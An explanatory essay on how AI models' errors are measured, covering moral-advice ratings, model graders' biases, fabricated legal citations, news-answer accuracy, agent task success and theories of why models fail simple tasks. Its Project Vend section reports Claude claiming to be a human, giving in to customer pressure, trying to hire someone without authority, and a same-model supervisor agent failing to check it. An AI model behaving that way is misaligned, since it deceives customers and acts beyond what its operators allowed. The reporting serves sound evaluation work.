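That result is a reason to be cautious about studies in which people preferred a model's moral advice. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found that people gave higher ratings to a model's explanations of why an act was wrong than to explanations written by people. The advantage was larger for acts that harmed someone than for breaches of convention. In 2025, Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah in The Ethicist, his New York Times column. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Scientific American reported on the comparison in *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*.

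In *A moral Turing test* (August 2026), Garcia, Qian and Palminteri asked people whether they agreed with an answer and who they thought had written it. The answers came from 30 people and two old models in the GPT-3.5 family, and covered 60 scenarios. Some had no moral content, some were impersonal dilemmas such as diverting a runaway trolley, and some were personal ones such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop it.

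The 153 raters identified the source correctly 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one, compared with 50% for guessing. They agreed more with people's answers on the scenarios without moral content and more with the models' answers on the personal dilemmas, though the preference for the models' answers was statistically significant only for the newer model. They also tended to disagree with answers they believed a machine had written, regardless of who wrote them.

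These raters may have liked the model's verdicts rather than its reasoning. The study's measure of agreement combined agreement with the yes-or-no decision and with the explanation. The newer model approved of personal sacrifices less often than people did, and raters tended to reject answers that mentioned saving lives by causing deaths. A program that ignored the stories and replied "No, killing is wrong" to every personal dilemma might also have done well.

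Style may also influence raters. Garcia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers and add typing errors. A new group of 77 raters then showed no preference for the model on personal dilemmas. This is only suggestive, because the preference for that model had not been statistically significant before the change. Lazar also says that length and style often sway raters, although his group's first study relied on raters.

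Even a fair rater who ignored style would see only one answer at a time, while competence shows in how answers change when the facts change. A rater who reads excellent advice to the mother who went out for drinks can't know that the model would have given her child equally warm advice if the child had asked. Ratings measure whether people find advice persuasive or helpful, which matters to a company that sells it. They would reveal more about competence if raters compared a model's answers to several versions of a case.

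Online ratings are also becoming less reliable as a record of human opinion. Kilov and colleagues cite a study in which AI helped produce up to 45% of the responses to a survey.

### Models that grade other people's work

Researchers often have a model do the grading because human raters are slow and expensive. Kilov and colleagues report that strong models agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general benchmarks. They also list several known biases in model graders, including preferences for answers in certain positions, longer answers, and the grader's own writing.

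Lianmin Zheng and colleagues measured these three biases in early models in 2023. They showed each model two similar answers, then reversed the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time and Claude v1 24%. GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured the answer shown first. To test for length bias, they padded answers with reworded copies of points already made. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 rated the padded version better in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. Compared with human raters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher and Claude v1 about 25% higher, but the data were too limited to show that either model favoured its own answers.

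The standard remedy for position bias is to grade each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Showing GPT-4 a few examples of good grading also raised its consistency from 65% to 77.5%. Reversing the order doesn't correct a bias towards length, because a grader that favours long answers will choose the longer one both times. Researchers can instead adjust the scores statistically for length. To limit self-preference, they can use a grader from a different company, or several graders.

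These remedies don't help if the grading model uses the wrong standard for a good answer, as GPT-5.4 did when Li and colleagues gave it notes that no longer applied. The problem is worse on moral questions, because a model can judge whether another model has identified what matters only if it can identify this itself. Kilov and colleagues liken having models grade each other to having students mark each other's homework.

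Sycophancy research also depends on such graders. Cheng and colleagues and Klem and Peters both used GPT-4o to label replies as validating or indirect. GPT-4o was also one of the eight models that Cheng and colleagues tested. They checked its labels against those of three human annotators on 750 examples, and it matched the majority more than 83% of the time on every measure. Klem and Peters's both-sides test needs no grader, because a program can compare two one-word verdicts.

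## Errors recorded in everyday and professional use

In laboratory tests, researchers choose the questions and count every answer. Records of real use cover the tasks people choose to bring to models, and they show the harm a mistake can do when someone acts on it. But few of these records show how often the model did the same job correctly, so we usually can't calculate an error rate. Few compare the model with people doing the same work, who also make mistakes.

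### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. Chatbots sometimes supply decisions that don't exist, for much the same reason that DeepSeek-V3 supplied false birthdays. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting examples of this in April 2025 and had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

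Charlotin's website, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, except for some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Most entries concern fake citations, but some involve false quotations or misdescribed real cases. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most entries involve people representing themselves.

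The number of filings that people wrote with AI is unknown. If it were a million, the 2,334 bad ones would be about 0.2%, and if it were ten million, about 0.02%. AI use is common. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates, the students who work at law firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The count of bad filings misses errors that no judge noticed, and it covers the United States better than other countries because American court records are easier to get. Charlotin doesn't track fake citations that people produced without AI, so his data can't show whether filings have become less accurate overall.

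Charlotin himself doesn't see hallucinations in court as a serious problem, and told Robert that he considers the number of cases fairly small. He has built a citation-checking program, which would give him a reason to exaggerate the problem rather than play it down.

Charlotin's count of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the first weeks of the fourth. He mostly credits better models and tools. That is plausible, but part of the decline may be due to a delay in finding cases. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each decision, about 1,630 of the cases now listed date from before 17 May, so he probably found about 175 of them later. Late discoveries could also close the gap of 59 cases between the second and third quarters.

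Less obvious errors may never reach the database. Hicks, writing for the Free Law Project, which builds free tools for checking citations, says AI's mistakes also include arguments that hurt the client in ways that are hard to notice. A judge who can't find a cited case knows something is wrong, but may see a weak argument as ordinary bad lawyering.

Tests of legal research software have a known number of attempts, so an error rate can be calculated. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in tools that look up legal documents before they answer. Those rates are far higher than the court records would suggest, but they measure errors in the tools' answers, which a lawyer can catch before filing.

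### A brief written with ChatGPT

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim that the airline asked a federal court in New York to dismiss. The claimant's lawyers had only a limited subscription to a legal research service, so they used ChatGPT to find decisions to help them oppose dismissal. Their filing cited at least six decisions that do not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with made-up quotations.

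When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written the copies too, and they cited more cases that did not exist.

In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented opinion. According to Charlotin's entry on the case, he punished them for more than the original mistake, finding that they had acted in bad faith, failed in their duty to check what they filed, and persisted after others raised doubts.

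ChatGPT invented the decisions and the copies of them. The lawyers also erred, by filing the citations without looking them up and by using ChatGPT to confirm its own output. A model's earlier text is part of the input for its next answer, so asking for a copy of a fake case may well produce a fake copy. A search of a full legal database covering both state and federal courts would have exposed all six fake decisions.

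People can also get an invented legal case from AI without opening a chatbot. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior British prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, apparently taken from an AI answer shown during an internet search. Two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the extract in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). An AI answer among search results is easy to mistake for something the search engine found, but the prosecutor should still have looked for the judgment itself.

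### How courts have responded

Judges have mostly treated these errors as failures to check. One American judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, writing that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse" (AFP, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). A fake citation doesn't prove that the argument it supported was wrong. The same judge granted part of the lawyer's motion, and Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits.

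In September 2026 a federal judge imposed a heavier penalty, barring a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordering him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. He had relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In June Mike Masnick reported on the website Techdirt that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, had filed a brief containing fake cases and then a corrected version containing more of them. It is hard to blame the software for the fake cases in the corrected version, because by then the lawyers knew what to look for.

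People without lawyers have a better excuse, because they may not know how to look up a case and, as Hicks points out, they often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer. But in one of the earliest entries in Charlotin's database, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented person's complaint and ordered them to pay the other side's legal costs.

Some courts now explicitly require citations to be checked. UNC Law Library describes a change to one state's court rules under which anyone submitting a filing must verify that the authorities it cites "exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies whether a chatbot or a lawyer made the error.

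### Answers about the news

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published a study it ran with the BBC of models' answers to questions about the news. The organisers generated and marked the answers themselves, so they could tell how many were sound, which Charlotin can't do for the filings. The questions came from real audiences but journalists put them to the models, so the study falls somewhere between a laboratory test and a record of use.

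For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists checked 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising (adding a slant that the source did not have). They could record no issues, some issues or significant issues.

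The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Poor sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

| | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%. An entirely true answer can count as having a significant issue if it names no source, so the 45% is not a rate of false answers, though people sometimes read it as one.

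Bad sourcing matters because it leaves readers unable to check a claim. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the answer relied on a satirical radio segment and presented its jokes as fact. The link it gave for the segment led instead to a video from the Telegraph, a British newspaper, and the video contained none of the information.

The rate of significant issues, excluding sourcing, varied widely with the type of question. The journalists found such issues in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which was still changing. The rate was 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup and 18% for "Is Türkiye in the EU?", where the issue was presumably missing context more often than a wrong yes or no.

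The assistants refused to answer 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. A lower refusal rate is an improvement if the questions were reasonable and the answers good, but the assistants would have done better to answer some of them by saying that the facts were unclear.

The figures call for care, partly because the journalists worked for broadcasters that compete with AI assistants for an audience, and the EBU was asking regulators to act against the companies that make the assistants. The request to use a particular broadcaster's reporting may also have caused sourcing problems that an ordinary user would not see. Nobody gave the same questions to a journalist with a few minutes to answer, so the study can't show how a person would have scored.

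The BBC repeated its own part of the work. In its first round, published in February 2025, 51% of answers had a significant issue, and in the second round 37% did. The organisers had adapted the method between rounds, so the comparison is rough, but a 14-point fall is large. The EBU said at the time that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still quoting the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). By then companies had replaced the models behind all those answers, and one person in ten was using chatbots for news.

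Unlike the EBU study, a newer test compared chatbots with an alternative, though with search engines rather than people. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Propaganda is a narrow part of the news, but for someone deciding where to look something up, a comparison with the alternative is more useful than an error rate alone.

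The EBU and BBC cite a survey in which just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. If an assistant misquotes a broadcaster, the error is the assistant's, but readers who trust it completely have no reason to check for one.

### A shop run by Claude

In 2025, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, an AI safety company, to have Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a month. Anthropic wanted to see how a model would manage over weeks, when each decision affects the next. Willison, in *Project Vend*, writes that the model, which Anthropic called Claudius, was told to stock popular products and make a profit, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could take notes, search the web, message customers and set prices.

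Claude lost money when it ran a store, according to The Decoder's article *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Employees talked it into giving discounts and free items, and into selling tungsten cubes, which had become an office craze, at a substantial loss. It quoted prices and delivery times without checking them. It also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

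The mistake was giving those discounts to nearly everyone who asked. Any one of them might look like good customer service, so a test of a single sale could easily have missed the problem. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, suggests that many of the errors came from training the model to be helpful, which led it to act like a friend who wants to be nice. This resembles the sycophancy that researchers find in personal advice, but here the effect was financial.

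For the second phase, Anthropic made many changes at once. It moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. It gave Claudius software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It also required the model to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the estimates became realistic. The shop rarely had a week in which it lost money, and it expanded to New York and London.

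Anthropic thinks the required checks were among the most useful changes. The experiment can't confirm this, because no second shop ran the new model with the old procedures. Anthropic admits that the customers had also changed, because its staff had begun to tire of asking for deals.

Adding a manager helped much less. Anthropic set up a second agent, a model that can act on its own, as chief executive and named it Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so Cash had many of the weaknesses it was supposed to correct. People who use one copy of a model to check another face the same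 risk.

The shop's new procedures also didn't cover everything customers might try. When an engineer proposed fixing a price now for onions to be delivered in January, both agents were ready to agree. A colleague then told them about a 1958 American law that bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay was below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, it accepted one employee's unsupported claim to speak for a whole department and then announced that a man called Mihir had been elected to run the business.

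Few human shopkeepers would have known about the onion law, but most would have asked for evidence of the votes. Anthropic did not have a person run a comparable shop, so nobody knows how much an experienced manager would have earned from the same customers. Many of those customers were trying to cause trouble, which helped expose weaknesses but makes it hard to estimate how often they would appear in an ordinary shop. Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters try the old and new set-ups in their newsroom, and the reporters also found ways to get things for free.

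Anthropic was partly responsible for some of the early losses because it had not given the model reliable information about its costs. Giving in to pressure was the model's own error, and better tools only partly fixed it. In the second phase, people caught the worst mistakes before they did harm. All the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### How often agents finish a task alone

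OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents finish, without human help, the tasks that the company's researchers give them. Its figures include successes as well as failures.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Coding agents' estimated success rates varied even more by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

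Length alone doesn't explain the failures. If a longer task were two shorter ones in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, the agents would finish about 21% of the longer tasks (0.46²), but they finished 35%. Either the agents fail at the same kinds of task regardless of length, or researchers hand over long tasks only when they expect the agents to succeed.

That choice affects every figure in the record. If researchers keep back work they think agents can't do, the success rates overstate how well agents would do on all of the researchers' work. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, in which case the rise since March understates the progress. OpenAI, which makes and sells these agents, estimated both the success rates and the time a person would need.

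The summary of Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks of the second type. Some of these may not be failures, because the 25% success rate counts only tasks completed without help, and the rest may include tasks that an agent finished after a short correction. The rate also doesn't distinguish agents that stopped and asked for that correction from agents that handed in broken code as finished, which is an important difference. People don't finish every task alone or on time either, and the figures include no human success rate for comparison.

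### Three withdrawn manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

Three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%, had been withdrawn after one day, but readers may take much longer to find other errors. That figure also leaves out any problems on which the model made no progress, so it is a poor measure of how often the model succeeds when it tries. OpenAI had warned that results without a computer-checked proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Each result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. A specialist could easily need longer than that to check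 one by hand, so models can now produce proofs faster than people can check them.

The model made the errors, and OpenAI posted the manuscripts without catching them. But the company had told readers which results still needed checking, and it withdrew the faulty ones within a day. In contrast, the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* presented their citations to a court as real and kept defending them after the other side could not find the cases.

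## Theories of why capable models fail at easy tasks

By late 2026 models were writing research mathematics, but two or three years earlier the leading ones could not reliably multiply two four-digit numbers unless they wrote out the steps or ran a program. Researchers explain failures like this in several ways, and they disagree about whether more training will help.

Song and colleagues sort failures partly by how widely they occur. Fundamental failures come from the design or training that LLMs share and affect many kinds of task, while others are specific to one area of application. Both kinds can make a model's answers change when someone alters a detail. Among the fundamental failures, Song and colleagues trace some biases to the way the network processes text in order, and others to the human writing it learned from or the preferences of its raters. Changes to training may remove the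 biases that come from training, but limits of the design will remain until someone changes it.

### Rare tasks and unlikely answers

Pretraining teaches a model to predict internet text, and McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that this training affects how the model performs later tasks. They predicted that models would do worse on tasks that are rare online than on equally simple common ones, and would make more errors when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text.

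One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People on online forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers. A shift of two, rot-2, is no harder but about 60 times rarer online. The sentence "Well, if they don't come, so be it" becomes

- "Jryy, vs gurl qba'g pbzr, fb or vg" in rot-13,
- "Ygnn, kh vjga fqp'v eqog, uq dg kv" in rot-2.

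A reader decodes the rot-2 version by moving each letter back two places, so Y becomes W, g becomes e and n becomes l. GPT-4 decoded the rot-13 version correctly, but its answer to the rot-2 version was "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it."

McCoy and colleagues then tested all 25 possible shifts on 100 ordinary sentences. GPT-4 was right 82% of the time with a shift of one, 76% with a shift of three and at least 50% with a shift of 13, which are the three most common shifts online. With every other shift, including two, it was right less than 3% of the time. Anyone who understands how to shift letters by one and by three can also shift them by two, so GPT-4 had apparently learned particular ciphers instead of the general method. But frequency doesn't fully explain the results, because a shift of 13 is by far the most common of the three, and GPT-4 did worse on it than on the other two.

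Tokenization does not explain these failures either, because GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of a sample of single-token words. The same pattern appeared in other tasks. GPT-4 formed acronyms correctly 76% of the time from the first letters of words, but 3% of the time from the second letters. It sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. With numbers, it scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order, both of which are common online, so sorting backwards is not hard in itself.

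The effect of unlikely answers follows from a rule of probability:

P(answer | question) is proportional to P(question | answer) × P(answer).

Only one sentence fits a given cipher text, so how common that sentence is shouldn't affect the decoding. But a model that decodes imperfectly will give other sentences some probability too. Suppose the cipher text seems to fit the right sentence three times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is ten times as common in ordinary text. The model will then rate the wrong sentence more than three times as probable as the right one. GPT-4's accuracy at decoding rot-13 fell from 51% when the hidden sentence was natural to 13% when its words were jumbled. The same bias towards familiar text would explain why models give the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition has changed.

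McCoy and colleagues claim only that such tasks are harder for models, and they mostly asked for answers without written reasoning. A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated several of the tests with o1-preview. On the original tasks, the gap between common and rare versions nearly vanished. The model formed first-letter acronyms correctly 100% of the time and second-letter ones 99.9% of the time. The gap returned on harder versions, such as sorting words that all begin with "i". Accuracy on ciphers also still depended on how likely the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. So reasoning training reduced the effect, and near-perfect scores on easy tasks partly hid what remained.

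What a model learned in training can also interfere with its use of facts in the prompt. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested models on the same questions about original database tables and about versions changed to contradict well-known facts. On the questions with the longest chains of reasoning, the small model Qwen3.5-2B scored 43% with the original tables and 35% with the changed ones. The larger Qwen3.5-9B scored higher on both, at 66% and 55%, but its drop was no smaller.

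### Limits on composing steps

Rarity can't fully explain failures at multiplication, because Nouha Dziri's team trained GPT-3 extensively on it and the model still failed when the two numbers had an unfamiliar combination of lengths. Dziri thinks models imitate solutions without grasping the procedure. If so, they should do worse as a problem needs more steps, as GPT-4 did. They should also fail at other tasks when the problems are bigger than those in training, as GPT-3 did on the logic puzzle about a row of houses.

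Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, looked for a cause of these failures in the transformer, the network design behind nearly all LLMs. In each layer of a transformer, units called attention heads give each token a weighted average of information from other tokens. All the information a token receives from the rest of the text in that layer has to fit into those averages.

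Suppose a prompt says who the mother of each of n people is, lists the mothers' professions, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer cannot answer all such questions correctly if

n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

where H is the number of heads, d is how many numbers each head outputs, and p is the number of bits used to store each number. If each of n mothers can have any of n professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and it takes n log₂ n bits to record which one is correct. The layer can pass on only H(d + 1)p bits about the list. When that is too few, two different lists produce the same result, and the layer must give the same answer to both. It can't simply fetch the one entry it needs, because it has not yet worked out who John's mother is.

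For a layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the right-hand side is 198,144, so the limit applies above roughly 14,000 people. With 20,000 people and randomly assigned facts, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 10%. But LLMs have dozens of layers, and Peng and colleagues say this argument does not work for more than one.

A different argument, based on memory, applies to transformers with many layers. A computer can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers using working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. Computer scientists call the class of problems solvable with this much memory L. They widely believe, but have not proved, that L leaves out some problems in two larger classes: NL, which allows the same memory plus lucky guesses, and P, which allows any reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. If they are right,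 no such transformer can reliably solve large cases of certain problems in a single pass. One is deciding whether a chain of permitted steps leads from a given start to a given finish. Another is working out the output of any given circuit, a network of simple operations.

Peng and colleagues believe this largely explains the failures Dziri found, and they cite multiplication as an example of a circuit. That link is weak, because the theorem is about circuits in general and multiplication is an easy one. A person doing long multiplication column by column needs to track only the current column, the place within it and a running total, which all fit in logarithmic memory.

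Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, removed the unproved assumption. They study a chain of L lookups (L is now a number), each of which needs the result of the one before. They prove that a transformer with L layers, in which tokens can draw only on earlier tokens, fails whenever

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. With the same sizes as before, the guarantee begins at prompts of about 10⁸⁵ tokens for one layer and about 10¹³⁵⁵ for two. So the theorem shows that a limit exists, but it does not apply to any prompt that anyone could write. One extra layer is also enough for a small transformer to solve the same chain.

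The results rest on different assumptions:

| Task | Network | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Two lookups in a row | One layer, immediate answer | None |
| A long chain of lookups | One layer, with written steps | None |
| Chains of permitted steps | Any fixed number of layers, immediate answer | L ≠ NL |
| Evaluating any circuit | Any fixed number of layers, immediate answer | L ≠ P |
| A chain of L lookups | L layers, immediate answer | None |

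None of these theorems assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which OpenAI's AI disproved in October 2026 by refuting a weaker hypothesis that SETH implies, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). SETH concerned k-SAT, a family of logic problems with n yes-or-no variables. It held that as k grows, no algorithm can do much better than trying all 2ⁿ combinations. Some other theorems about transformers did assume SETH and have lost their support, but they concern how quickly software can run a transformer, not which questions it can answer. The refutation has no practical effect on speed because, according to Szeider in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the new algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

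Earlier that month OpenAI had also released a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports. The proof concerns the class L but does not settle whether L equals NL.

Peng's explanation is that a larger model can solve harder problems, but people can always make the problems larger again. Any machine of a fixed size, including a pocket calculator, has this limit. Quanta Magazine interpreted the work of Peng and his colleagues more dramatically, taking it to mean that some problems will always be beyond transformers.

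### Why written steps help

Most of these limits apply to a model that has to answer immediately. A model that first writes "John's mother is Helen" splits one difficult question into two easy ones, because Helen's name is then in the text and the model can look up her profession. Chen and colleagues prove that a single-layer transformer can solve their chain of L lookups by writing L steps. They also cite earlier proofs that a transformer with enough written steps could run any polynomial-time algorithm.

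Peng and colleagues prove that, for long chains, the number of written steps a single layer needs grows at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)), so a hundred times as many people can require ten times as many steps. Haotian Ye, who worked on another proof that written steps help, told Quanta Magazine that such results describe what a model could do in theory, and that its training determines how close it comes to that.

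*Counting on Thinking* (2026) tested whether seven models could tell which of two letters appeared more often in a sequence. When the models answered immediately, they did about as badly as an uninformed guess or worse, and their answers depended far too much on the last few letters. When they could reason first, they gave nearly equal weight to every position. A single attention head could compare the two letters by averaging over the whole sequence, but the models had apparently not learned to do this. Their failures when answering immediately are therefore unlikely to come from a limit of their design.

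### What stops a network from learning to multiply

Transformers' errors in four-digit multiplication also seem to come from a failure of learning. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers on 80,800 examples. A network with two layers and four heads got about 81% of individual digits right, but fewer than 1% of the complete answers. A network with 12 layers did no better.

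Long multiplication works column by column. In 12 × 34, the units digit is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives 0 and carries 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. When you multiply two four-digit numbers, the units digit of the answer depends on only one product of digits, but the fourth digit from the right depends on ten, because the carries bring in all the earlier columns. The network first learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, then the third from the right, but never learned the four in between.

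Training adjusts a network in small steps, each of which reduces the penalty for wrong predictions. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network had reached a local optimum, a state that small steps could not improve even though a much better state existed. They found two ways to avoid this.

The first was to include the written working in the training examples and then remove it bit by bit, until only the question and the answer remained. The same small network then got every test problem right without writing any steps. Bai and colleagues found that its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected the products needed for each column. They could also calculate each column's running total from the network's internal numbers with a simple formula, which worked much less well on the network that had failed.

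In the other repair, Bai and colleagues trained the network to predict each column's running total as well as the digits of the answer. Accuracy rose to 99% without the network writing out any working.

The networks that succeeded had the same number of layers and heads as the one that failed, so the design does not prevent multiplication. Bai and colleagues tested no model with more than 12 layers, and they cite a model with two billion parameters that reached 95% after ordinary training. *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a University of Chicago article about the study, therefore goes beyond the evidence when it says that a model stays stuck "no matter how long it trains or how large it scales".

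*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes models' failures at multiplication to the way people write the problem. In a single line of text, the digits that need multiplying together are far apart. In a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 adjustable numbers can do the task. However, the grid makes the task much easier because it already pairs up the digits. Quanta Magazine describes a milder change by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who marked each digit with its position. A model trained to add 20-digit numbers could then add 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% without the marks.

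All these repairs depend on someone knowing how to do the task. Bai and colleagues could train the network to track the running total because people understand long multiplication. It is much less clear what a network should track to account for the fact that a car has to be at the car wash.

### Uneven training and weak vision

Reasoning models get most of their practice in maths and programming, where software can check the answers. Tactful advice and sensible priorities are much harder to check. If models get their abilities from this kind of practice, how well they do a task should depend more on how easily it can be checked than on how easy people find it. The results of Humanity's First Exam fit this theory, since models did best on maths and symbols, where people did worst. The evidence is indirect because the largest developers don't publish full details of what their models practise.

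*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) tested part of this idea on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. It compared models trained on example answers with models that practised and were rewarded for correct answers. When small changes to the test stories reversed the right answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike", accuracy fell by 14% to 17% for the models trained on examples, but by only 5% to 8% for those trained with rewards. So practice with automatic checking can improve social reasoning too, if someone first turns it into questions with definite answers, which is much harder to do for moral advice.

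Models miscount the mugs in a picture even though the number is easy to check, so a lack of checkable answers doesn't explain this failure. Another explanation is that models lose visual detail before they start reasoning, when software converts the picture into numbers. If the conversion loses the boundary between two overlapping keys, later reasoning can't recover it. If this explanation is right, extra reasoning should help more with text than with pictures, which is what Kelly and colleagues found. But the same result would appear if the numbers contained the detail and the model had never learned to use it.

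### Which failures more training should remove

If uneven training is the cause, a failure should fade once developers train models on the task, and new failures will appear on tasks that training still doesn't cover. More training or better image software could also improve poor vision. GPT-6.2 Astra already does about as well on the First Exam's picture questions as on its reasoning and language questions.

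If rarity is the cause, larger models should fail less. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analyse a simplified network that has room for only N features, which are patterns that help with a task. It keeps the N features with the highest utility,

u = π × λ

where π is how often the task occurs and λ is how much the feature matters to it. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the training data and another 5%, and that the features of each have values of λ of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature has 0.05. A network with room for four features uses all of them on the common task, however much data it sees. A network with room for five also learns something about the rare one.

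Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in real language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. Only the larger ones learned tasks that were both rare and complex. On this account, making models larger should fix any particular failure caused by rarity, but there will always be even rarer tasks. Developers who want a model to learn one of these tasks don't have to wait for a larger model, because training on more examples of the task raises π.

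Bai and colleagues' multiplication study suggests that more of the same training may not help. Their network was no better after 60 passes through the data than after 13, but changing what it had to predict fixed the problem almost completely.

Only the theorems about composing steps predict a lasting failure, and only when a model of fixed size answers a large enough problem immediately. They don't explain the car wash error, because that problem takes very few steps, and they don't rule out success when a model writes out its steps or uses a calculator.

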